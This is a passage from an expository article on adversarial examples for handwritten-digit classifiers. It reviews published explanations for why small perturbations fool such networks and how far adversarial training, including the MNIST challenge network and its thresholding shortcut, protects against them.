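At t = d the gap is zero. At t = 2d it is −g₀, and the network is as confident in "2" as it was in "7". Going from 99 percent confidence in the right answer to 99 percent confidence in the wrong one therefore takes twice the distance to the boundary. For a digit at the median L2 distance of 1.1, the total would be 2.2. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) also describes adversarial examples as images moved a tiny distance to the boundary and then the same distance beyond it.

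Twice the distance is needed only to match the original confidence. If the network starts out more certain, its confidence in the wrong label rises faster once the image is past the boundary:

| Distance moved | Confidence in "2" if "7" started at 99% | If "7" started at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| d | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25d | 76% | 97% |
| 1.5d | 91% | 99.9% |
| 2d | 99% | 99.9999% |

In the last column, the wrong answer reaches 99 percent confidence when the change to the image is only a third larger than the change needed to reach the boundary. Digit networks often classify clean digits with extremely high confidence, so a confident error may require much less than twice the smallest change that produces an error.

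A model can be highly confident about an image that lies close to the decision boundary. Confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, while distance also depends on how steeply that gap falls as the pixels change. Two digits with the same confidence can therefore need perturbations of very different sizes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) proposes using mismatches between confidence and distance to find images that a model labels wrongly with high confidence.

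In one example from Hummel and colleagues, their network labelled a clean 7 correctly with 99.86 percent confidence, but after an FGSM step of 0.15 it labelled the image "1" with 70.69 percent confidence. If the remaining probability went to the other digit each time, the logit for 7 minus the logit for 1 fell from 6.6 to −0.9. If that difference falls in a straight line as the step grows, the label changed at a step of about 0.13, and an error with 99 percent confidence would take a step of about 0.22.

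Enlarging a perturbation beyond the smallest size that fools the network makes the change easier to see. Rozsa and colleagues found that even a slight increase made the digit less similar to the original.

### Confidence after larger changes

The best-known confidence figures for MNIST come from images well past the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.25, about three times the median L∞ distance for the CNN that Schott and colleagues tested. Neither of the two networks in the first rows of this table is convolutional:

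| Model | Error rate at 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also varies the size of the FGSM step on a single image of a 4. The maxout network's ten scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes while its lead over the other labels grew. This supports the straight-line model, at least roughly, and explains why a large step produces such a confident error.

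Whether a budget of 0.25 counts as small is debatable. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should cope with such changes, because MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink and people can still read the digits. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see, unlike those that fool deep networks on photographs. They can both be right, since a digit can look clearly altered and still be legible. But the 79.3 percent figure is then evidence of confident errors on visibly altered digits, and we can learn little from it about changes that nobody would notice.

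The radial basis function (RBF) network shows that a classifier can be wrong without being confident. Each class has a reference point, and a class's probability falls towards zero as the image moves away from that point. The probabilities do not have to add up to 100 percent, so all ten can be low. The network's average confidence was 60.6 percent on clean digits and 1.2 percent on the altered digits it got wrong. However, RBF units tolerate little variation in how people write a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks on the same principle, but every version that resisted the attack did poorly even on its training data.

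### Confident labels for images of nothing

A network can be highly confident about an image that shows no digit at all. Such images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, since a person would not give them any of the ten labels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune drew attention to them in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) and called them fooling images. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, Nguyen's team produced the images through tens of thousands of generations of simulated evolution.

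Goodfellow and colleagues argued that no such search is necessary on MNIST. They fed 10,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50 percent. The maxout network failed on 98.35 percent of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent. It labelled 45 percent of those samples "5" and none of them "8". The linear classifier failed on 59.8 percent, with an average confidence of 70.8 percent. The RBF network failed on none.

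However, this noise was unusually strong. Its values had a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them were below 0 or above 1, outside the range of a real image. In a linear model, scores become more extreme the farther an input lies from the training data, so the test exaggerates the effect of noise within that range.

Schott and colleagues ran a stricter test on their standard CNN. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of a chosen digit until it reached 90 percent. They also added the "none of these" option that softmax normally lacks. To do this, they added a constant to each class's exponentiated score, so that all ten probabilities approach 10 percent when every score is low. With the constant they chose for the CNN, a class needs a score of about 16 to reach 90 percent, even when the other scores are low. The CNN still gave 90 percent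 or more to images that looked nothing like a digit. The class scores themselves can therefore be high for meaningless images, so the missing option is only part of the problem.

Training on noise helps only against the same kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on clean digits. Adding a single FGSM step to the noise fooled it again.

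## Why do such errors lie so close to correctly classified digits?

Researchers have attributed these errors to overfitting, linearity, fragile patterns in the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the way networks pack features together. They have tested most of these explanations on colour photographs or artificial data, so the evidence about digit CNNs is often indirect.

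### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training images that do not hold for new ones. A flexible network might draw a decision boundary that winds between its training images and happens to pass close to many of them. If so, a second network trained on different images would have weak spots elsewhere, and a perturbation designed for one network should hardly affect the other.

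Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. None of the three was convolutional. A and C had the same design, while B had larger layers. The researchers then found the smallest perturbations that made A mislabel every test digit, and ran the altered digits through B and C. They also tried the same perturbations stretched to an L2 length of 2.8:

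| Network | Error rate at a length of about 1.7 | Error rate at a length of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B (same training digits, larger layers) | 26.2% | 98% |
| C (different training digits, same design) | 5.9% | 43% |
| C, with random noise instead | 2.4% | 2.7% |

A perturbation transfers if it also fools a network it wasn't designed for. At a length of 2.8, perturbations designed for A fooled C 16 times as often as noise did. A and C shared no training digits, so overfitting to particular digits cannot explain this transfer.

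However, the smallest perturbations transferred poorly. C already mislabelled 2.1 percent of the clean test digits, and these perturbations added less than four percentage points to that error rate. Such a perturbation barely moves a digit across A's boundary, so it fails on C if C's boundary is even slightly farther away. Each network may also have some weak spots that the other doesn't share.

Small perturbations also fool classifiers that are too simple to overfit much. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier that mislabelled 6.7 percent of its training digits and 7.4 percent of the test digits, so it overfit very little. Perturbations with an average length of 1.7 were enough to make it mislabel every training digit, and that average was only slightly higher than for their network with two hidden layers.

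Overfitting can still cause adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a CNN to tell all-black images from all-white ones. He added slight noise to the pixels and gave 10 percent of the images the wrong label. Pixel brightness ran from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can solve this task while withstanding any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. The CNN was also robust after one pass through its 10,000 training images. By the end of training, it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels as well, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its classification of almost every test image. A network's output has to change steeply over a tiny distance to give one white image a different label from the nearly identical images around it.

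MNIST cannot have nearly that many wrong labels, since CNN predictions match about 99 percent of the labels in its test set. Label errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial digits.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed almost the opposite in 2014, that networks are vulnerable because they are too simple. Networks are built from nearly linear parts that compute weighted sums, so tiny changes to hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in the output. This hypothesis explains why a single FGSM step works so well. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models: models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a perturbation that opposes one model's weights will also oppose the other's.

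The sum explains why a designed perturbation does more damage than random noise, but not why the boundary is so close. Suppose we replace every pixel of a digit with a block of four identical pixels, each with a quarter of the original weight. A linear classifier then gives every clean digit the same score as before. An attacker with the same L∞ budget can also shift the score by as much as before, because the four weights add up to the original one. But the typical effect of random noise halves, because the noise in the four pixels partly cancels out. Having more pixels therefore widens the gap between the effects of an attack and of noise without bringing the boundary any closer.

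Exactly linear classifiers can also differ a great deal in robustness. Szegedy and colleagues trained three of them with different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

| Weight decay | Test error | Average L2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 3.9 |

The strongest penalty more than doubled the perturbation needed to cause an error, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. The distance from a correctly classified digit to such errors therefore depends on which weights the classifier learns. This does not explain why training favours weights that are easy to exploit.

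### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) answered this question in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* with an artificial problem in which the most accurate classifier is bound to be fragile. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class in, say, 95 percent of examples and its opposite in the rest. The other features are weak, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1.

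Suppose there are 784 weak features, as many as an MNIST digit has pixels, and each has a mean of ±3/√784, or about ±0.107, depending on the class. The sign of each weak feature gives the right class only 54 percent of the time. But for class +1, the sum of all 784 has a mean of 784 × 0.107 = 84 and a standard deviation of √784 = 28. The sum has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it gives the right class 99.87 percent of the time. The strong feature is right only 95 percent of the time, so a classifier that maximises accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

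Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.214 against the true class, about a fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation. For class +1, the mean of each weak feature drops from +0.107 to −0.107 and the mean of their sum from +84 to −84, so the sign of the sum is right only 0.13 percent of the time. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.786 but stays positive, so a classifier that uses only its sign is still right 95 percent of the time.

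No cleverer combination of the features avoids this trade-off. After the attack, a class +1 example with a correct strong feature has the same weak features, statistically, as a clean class −1 example with a misleading strong feature. The strong features also match, apart from a small shift that the attacker can leave out. A classifier that labels one kind of example correctly must therefore get the other wrong. The attacked examples make up 95 percent of their class and the misleading ones only 5 percent of theirs. If the classifier's clean error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack can be at most

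(0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ.

A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19 percent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 percent can have at most 76 percent. More training data would not help, because the weak features do predict the class. Tsipras and colleagues add that this could be one reason adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since any two classifiers trained on such data will rely on the same weak features.

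Tsipras and colleagues checked the idea on MNIST with linear classifiers. Ordinary training gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust classifier gave no weight to features whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. An ordinary classifier became robust, without seeing any attacked images, when they trained it only on the better-correlated features. Adding the weaker ones back raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is direct evidence from digits, though not from CNNs. They also note that noise can produce fragile features when training data are limited.

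The trade-off between accuracy and robustness should be much milder on digits than in the artificial problem, because it requires the strong feature to be wrong some of the time. If that feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust. On MNIST, the shape of the strokes is close to such a feature, since people can read nearly every digit from it.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

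Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With classes y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image within the budget. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative. In the artificial problem, the mean of the weak features is itself a useful, non-robust feature, since y · f(x) averages 0.107 on clean examples and −0.107 under attack.

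To find out whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to recognise objects, they built a new training set from CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a standard network on the original photographs.
2. For every training image they chose a target class. In one version the target was random. In the other it depended on the original class, so that, for instance, every ship might become a truck.
3. They perturbed each image slightly until the network labelled it as the target class.
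4. They replaced the image's label with the target. To a person, the new training set consists of ships labelled "truck" and other obvious mistakes.
5. They trained a new network on these images and labels only.
6. They tested it on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs:

| Training data | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet version |
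|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, a network that learned only the features people see would do worse than that, because it would classify clean ships as trucks. The new network could have reached 43.7 percent only by learning something in the perturbations that also marks real trucks.

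The result with random targets is weaker evidence because the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, as Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images using only ten features that he had proved robust. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy on clean images, so at least part of the 63.3 percent could come from robust features. In the version with fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8 percent, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

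Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activity as the training image in the last hidden layer of a network trained to resist attacks. They then gave the altered photograph the training image's label. It should contain only the features that the robust network uses, since anything left over from the unrelated photograph has no connection with the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was markedly more robust than usual. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The same training method can therefore produce a fragile or a fairly robust network, depending on what the images contain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026)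 repeated both tests, again finding good accuracy after training on images that look mislabelled and some robustness after training on the filtered ones.

If networks share non-robust features, those that learn more from the perturbed images should also be easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, and the designs that reached higher accuracy on clean images were also fooled more often by these perturbations.

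### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are simply errors of one network. To find them, he modified PGD, which normally searches for a perturbation that makes the target network output a given wrong class. His version also favours perturbations that ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, still label correctly. This steers the search away from patterns that all the networks share and towards quirks of the target network.

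He ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, then repeated the relabelling experiment with each set of perturbed images. Every image received the next class in the list as its new label, so that ships became trucks:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: correct labels for clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
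| After training on the relabelled images: labels shifted by one class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The perturbations from Nakkiran's attack almost always fooled the network they were made for but rarely transferred to others. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the target classes. Instead, it learned to call ships trucks, as a person would have from the same wrong labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases adversarial bugs and argues for treating them separately from adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features.

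The figures for ordinary PGD also show that networks do not always prefer non-robust features when both kinds are available. The new network followed the visible objects 40.4 percent of the time and the perturbations 23.7 percent. With an L2 budget, it followed the perturbations more often, at 33.2 percent compared with 27.3 percent for the visible objects.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They had meant only that non-robust features exist and that fixing a network's individual errors will not remove them, not that all adversarial examples come from such features. They also took the failure to transfer as support for their view, because the perturbations that a new network learned nothing from were the same ones that did not fool it.

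These relabelling results all come from photographs rather than digits. MNIST may have fewer non-robust features than photographs do, because most of its pixels are plain black or white and a typical digit has only two or three independent directions in which a short perturbation fools the network. This is a guess, and the experiments on photographs cannot settle it.

### The geometry of many dimensions

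Another explanation does not depend on fragile patterns. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. Distance from the centre separates the two classes perfectly, and the supply of training points is unlimited. One network made no errors on millions of random test points, but a search along the sphere found mislabelled points close to correctly labelled ones.

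The reason lies in where the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is. Suppose a network is wrong only inside a circular cap around the north pole of the inner sphere. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, most points are far from a small cap. In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500 = 0.045. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north, and even a very small cap has to reach almost down to the equator. The table gives the distance from a point on the equator to the edge of the cap:

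| Share of the sphere inside the cap | 3 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 1.37 | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 1.41 | 0.21 |

In 500 dimensions, if a network is wrong about one point in a million, half of all points lie within 0.21 of an error. That is less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, and far less than the typical distance of 1.41 between two random points on the sphere. This calculation assumes that the errors form a cap. If they covered the same area in any other shape, they would lie at least as close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The errors of their trained networks lay almost as far away as the theorem allows.

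On the spheres, errors can be rare and yet close to almost every point even when they all lie in a single cap with a smooth edge. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that errors can be both rare and close to almost every image because they form countless scattered pockets, like the rational numbers among the real numbers.

The limit does not explain why the errors of ordinary digit networks lie so close to correctly classified digits. Its exact figures do not carry over to MNIST, whose digits are not spread evenly over a sphere. More importantly, two digit networks with similar error rates can differ greatly in robustness. The standard CNN of Schott and colleagues and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks both mislabel about 1 percent of clean digits, but under attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the first got none right and the second almost 89 percent. If the error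 rate determined the distance, the two should have been about equally easy to fool, so the standard network's errors lie much closer than geometry requires.

### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A feature here is a property of the image, such as the presence of a closed loop, that a layer represents as a direction in its activity. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features as directions at right angles to one another, so activating one feature does not affect the reading of the others. If the layer has to represent 100 features, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

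An attacker can break that condition. Suppose the direction for "loop" overlaps by 0.1 with 50 other features. A normal digit might activate two of them at full strength, which raises the reading for "loop" by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, a signal small enough that the network can learn to ignore it. If an attacker activates all 50 at a fifth of full strength, the reading rises by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as for a real loop. The arithmetic is the same as in the linearity hypothesis, but the small contributions come from overlapping features inside the network as well as from pixels.

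Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity and attacked each with a perturbation a tenth as long as a typical input. Networks that packed more features into each dimension were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features settled into pairs that point in opposite directions. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about half that in the ordinary networks.

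Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, a CNN trained on ImageNet photographs. No one can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders did this more accurately for CNNs trained to resist attacks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the CNN, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. They could not vary the amount of superposition in a CNN to see how its robustness changed, so they tested whether superposition affects robustness in the small networks only.

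Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first circulated in 2025, used a task in which the true class of an altered input is always known. Each input contains several amounts of evidence for each class, and the class with the largest total is correct. A linear network must work this out after squeezing the input through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at every budget produced no adversarial example. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer had also changed the correct answer. When they kept the layer at two units and added classes, robust accuracy fell:

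| Classes per unit | Robust accuracy with two units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% |
| 3 | 31.0% |
| 4 | 11.1% |

With five units it fell from 92.0 to 33.5 percent over the same range. This is the paper's strongest evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues also derived the ideal perturbation from the overlaps between classes and found that PGD's perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In a linear network, though, a gradient attack should follow that direction with or without superposition, because their formula is the gradient of the gap between two class scores.

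Results on the same task suggest that perturbations may transfer because networks arrange their features similarly. When the amounts of evidence for different classes were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5 percent of perturbations transferred. When the classes were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98 percent transferred.

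The results on real images are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on four collections of colour photographs, and put a narrow layer before the class scores. When this layer had only two units for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. In ResNet-50, a CNN, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. But the transformers did not become much more robust as the overlap decreased. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5 percent with two units and 13.8 percent with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 58 to 89 percent. Superposition in this layer therefore affects the form an attack takes, but removing most of it did little to prevent attacks.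 There may be further superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not alter.

Both papers include CNNs, but neither tested handwritten digits. The small digit CNN in the Keras example computes its ten class scores from 1,600 numbers, which are enough to represent the classes without superposing them, though its earlier layers may well superpose other features.

### Which explanations can be true together

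Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. In the problem by Tsipras and colleagues, the data contain hundreds of weak patterns, and the classifier's linearity lets an attacker's small changes to them add up. Superposition concerns how a network stores the patterns it has learned. Stevinson and colleagues accept that several causes contribute, and describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

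Results on digits support the second half of that description. The linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues connect 784 pixels directly to ten scores, with no hidden layer in which to pack features, and they still have adversarial examples nearby. But linearity alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples, since Stevinson and colleagues' linear network with one unit per class had none.

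An adversarial example is more likely to fool a second network if it exploits a pattern in the data than if it exploits a quirk that the first network picked up from its random start or from a few mislabelled images. The 43 percent transfer between digit networks with no training images in common is therefore good evidence that digit classifiers share a weakness. However, it does not show whether they share non-robust features or similar arrangements of overlapping features.

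The relabelling experiment doesn't settle that question either. Ilyas and colleagues read it as proof that the perturbations contain real patterns from the target class. Gorton and Lewis reply that a perturbation could activate a mix of useful features that happen to overlap with that class, and that a new network could learn from this mix if it arranges its features in a similar way. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. So far, the evidence from photographs favours the explanation based on the data. Filtering the training images made ordinary networks markedly more robust, while giving the last layer of a transformer enough room for every class hardly helped.

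## How far does training on attacked images protect a digit classifier?

The most direct defence against adversarial examples is to generate them during training and teach the network to label them correctly. On MNIST, this works well against the kind of change used in training. But much of the gain comes from a shortcut that can leave the network weaker against other kinds of change.

### The worst case as a training goal

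Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖r‖ ≤ ε) J(θ, x + r, y) ]

E is the average over labelled digits. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation r that raises the loss J the most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights θ that keep even that loss low.

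If the cross-entropy loss on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 50 percent and so classifies the image correctly. A digit whose inner maximum is below ln 2 is therefore guaranteed to have no adversarial example within the budget.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a CNN of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Each round of adversarial training has four steps:

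1. Take a small batch of labelled digits.
2. Attack each digit with PGD, using the network's current weights and a random starting point.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the attacked digits, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Discard the attacked digits and continue with the next batch.

The attack must be rerun each time because the weights have changed and the previous round's perturbations may no longer fool the network. One starting point per image is enough, since the network trains on every image many times and the attack starts from a different point each time. This takes more computation than ordinary training. The 40 attack steps used on MNIST need 40 backward passes through the network, while ordinary training needs only one to update the weights.

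The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. An attacker who already has the best perturbation gains almost nothing from adjusting it after a tiny change in the weights, so the slope of the loss at the old perturbation is also the slope of the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an attack that finds the true maximum, neither of which holds here. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked digits fell steadily during training.

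### A larger network and a stronger attack

Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training. An ordinary network only has to separate points, one for each training digit. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, a robust network has to separate cubes with sides of up to 0.6, each centred on a digit. A straight boundary that separates two groups of points may cut through some of the cubes, and avoiding them all takes a more complicated boundary.

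Mądry and colleagues tested this with a CNN that had only 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a further layer, and then doubled its size repeatedly. The small versions were accurate after ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. No attack can change a constant answer. If a network gives each digit a probability of 10 percent whatever the image, its loss is always ln 10, or about 2.3. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below that, using the image would not reduce the loss it is trained to minimize.

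The attack used in training also has to be strong. Networks trained on FGSM images at the full budget learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, but they did poorly on clean digits and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller budgets, where the two attacks differ little, FGSM is a reasonable substitute for PGD in training.

For their main MNIST results, Mądry and colleagues used a network with convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, it labelled 99.2 percent of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4 percent after an FGSM step of 0.3. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean digits by only 0.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack to 89.3 percent. Attackers who had to compute their perturbations on another network did much worse. Even when that network was a second copy trained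 in the same way, accuracy never fell below 95.7 percent.

### The public challenge

Because so many defences had failed once other researchers attacked them, the team also put its network up for attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published the training code and the design but kept the weights secret, and invited anyone to submit altered versions of the 10,000 test digits. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. The best entry in this first phase brought accuracy down to 92.76 percent. In October 2017 they released the weights, and a second leaderboard followed for attacks that use them:

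| Date of entry | Attack | Digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The 88.79 percent was the best-known figure for this defence in 2018. Attacks over the next three years lowered it by less than one percentage point, and the August 2021 entry is still at the top of the table. The challenge stopped accepting submissions in May 2022, so any stronger attack found since then would not appear there.

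This is strong evidence that the network's robustness to changes of this size is real. Many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 lost all their robustness to the first attack designed for them, while this one lost 1.6 percentage points in nearly four years of public attempts. But every entry was limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3, the same limit used in the network's training.

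### The same network under other distances

Schott and colleagues downloaded the network and attacked it in all three distances. The next table compares it with their standard CNN and with their CNN that rounds every pixel to black or white. For each distance, it gives the median adversarial distance and then the robust accuracy at a fixed budget:

| Network | L∞ median / accuracy at 0.3 | L2 median / accuracy at 1.5 | L0 median / accuracy at 12 pixels |
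|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| Rounding CNN | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |

Adversarial training made the median perturbation needed to fool the network more than four times as large in L∞ and about a quarter larger in L2. In L0, it made the network easier to fool. Changing four pixels was enough for half of the digits, compared with nine for the standard CNN, and changing twelve was enough for every digit.

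Schott and colleagues concluded that the defence "overfits" on the L∞ distance, and that under L2 and L0 the defended network is as easy to fool as an undefended one. That is a little too harsh for L2. The medians are close, but at a budget of 1.5 the defended network still labelled 35 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 8 percent for the standard one. Under L0, the defended network is, if anything, easier to fool, even when the pixels are changed at random. Salt-and-pepper noise had to change 44 pixels to fool the standard CNN on half of the digits, but only about 14 to fool the defended one.

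Mądry and colleagues had judged the network's L2 robustness more favourably. In their tests with PGD, it kept quite good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5, which they thought might confuse people too. Schott and colleagues also found a large median perturbation, 4.8, when they ran repeated gradient steps in L2, and DeepFool's median was 9.0. But the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, found adversarial examples at a median of 1.4. It did far better without the network's weights than the other attacks did with them, which Athalye and colleagues listed as a symptom of masked gradients. The network's gradients are fairly informative about small changes to many pixels but misleading about large changes to a few.

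### The thresholding shortcut

The network's first layer explains much of this pattern. Mądry and colleagues inspected two adversarially trained copies and found that each used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters. Each of those three had a single weight that was not zero, so it did not respond to edges or strokes. It took the brightness x of one pixel and computed

max(0, αx − β)

for some constants α and β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. A black background pixel gives 0. If an attacker raises it to 0.3, it still gives 0, and nothing of the change reaches the next layer. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so a filter like this removes most of an L∞ attack at once. Changes to the ink do get through. A white pixel normally gives 0.6, but it gives 0.3 if the attacker darkens it to 0.7, and the later layers have to cope with that.

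The same filter does not protect against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, because a background pixel turned fully white gives 0.6, just as real ink does. The filter also helps explain the misleading gradients. Its output is zero for every brightness below 0.4, so its slope there is also zero, and a gradient attack can't detect that a much brighter pixel would change the output. This probably accounts for much of the gap between the gradient attacks and the Boundary Attack in L2, although neither team tested that directly.

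Rounding each pixel to black or white is a cruder version of the same idea and needs no adversarial training. It restores white pixels that an attacker has darkened to 0.7 and black pixels brightened to 0.3. If every MNIST pixel were exactly black or white, rounding would undo any L∞ attack with a budget below 0.5, and the rounding CNN's robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy of 98.5 percent.

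The rounding CNN's actual robust accuracy was 64 percent because of the grey pixels. A change of 0.3 can carry any pixel with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.8 across the rounding threshold of 0.5. If the attacker raises a pixel from 0.4 to 0.55, rounding turns it white instead of black, so a change of 0.15 reaches the network as a change of 1. These pixels lie mostly at the edges of strokes, so the attacker can thicken a stroke by one pixel in one place and thin it by one pixel in another. Rounding also lets the attacker make such changes with little L2 distance, since a pixel at 0.45 flips after a change of only 0.05. This is a likely reason the rounding CNN had a smaller median L2 distance than the standard one.

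Schott and colleagues argued that adversarial training does not do much better than rounding. The two networks have the same median L∞ distance, 0.34. At the budget of 0.3, though, the adversarially trained network mislabelled 12 percent of the digits and the rounding network 36 percent, so the later layers must have learned something useful beyond rounding. Training mainly strengthened the network against changes up to the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues reported that accuracy drops sharply soon after the budget passes 0.3.

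The two teams also judged the shortcut differently. Mądry and colleagues regarded thresholding as a sensible trick that a person might also think of, while Schott and colleagues took it as a sign that the network had not learned better features of digits. Both descriptions are accurate. Thresholding correctly solves the problem that the min-max objective states for images that are almost entirely black and white, and nothing in the objective favours loops and strokes over thresholds. It would help much less with photographs, in which most pixels are between black and white.

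### Several distances at once

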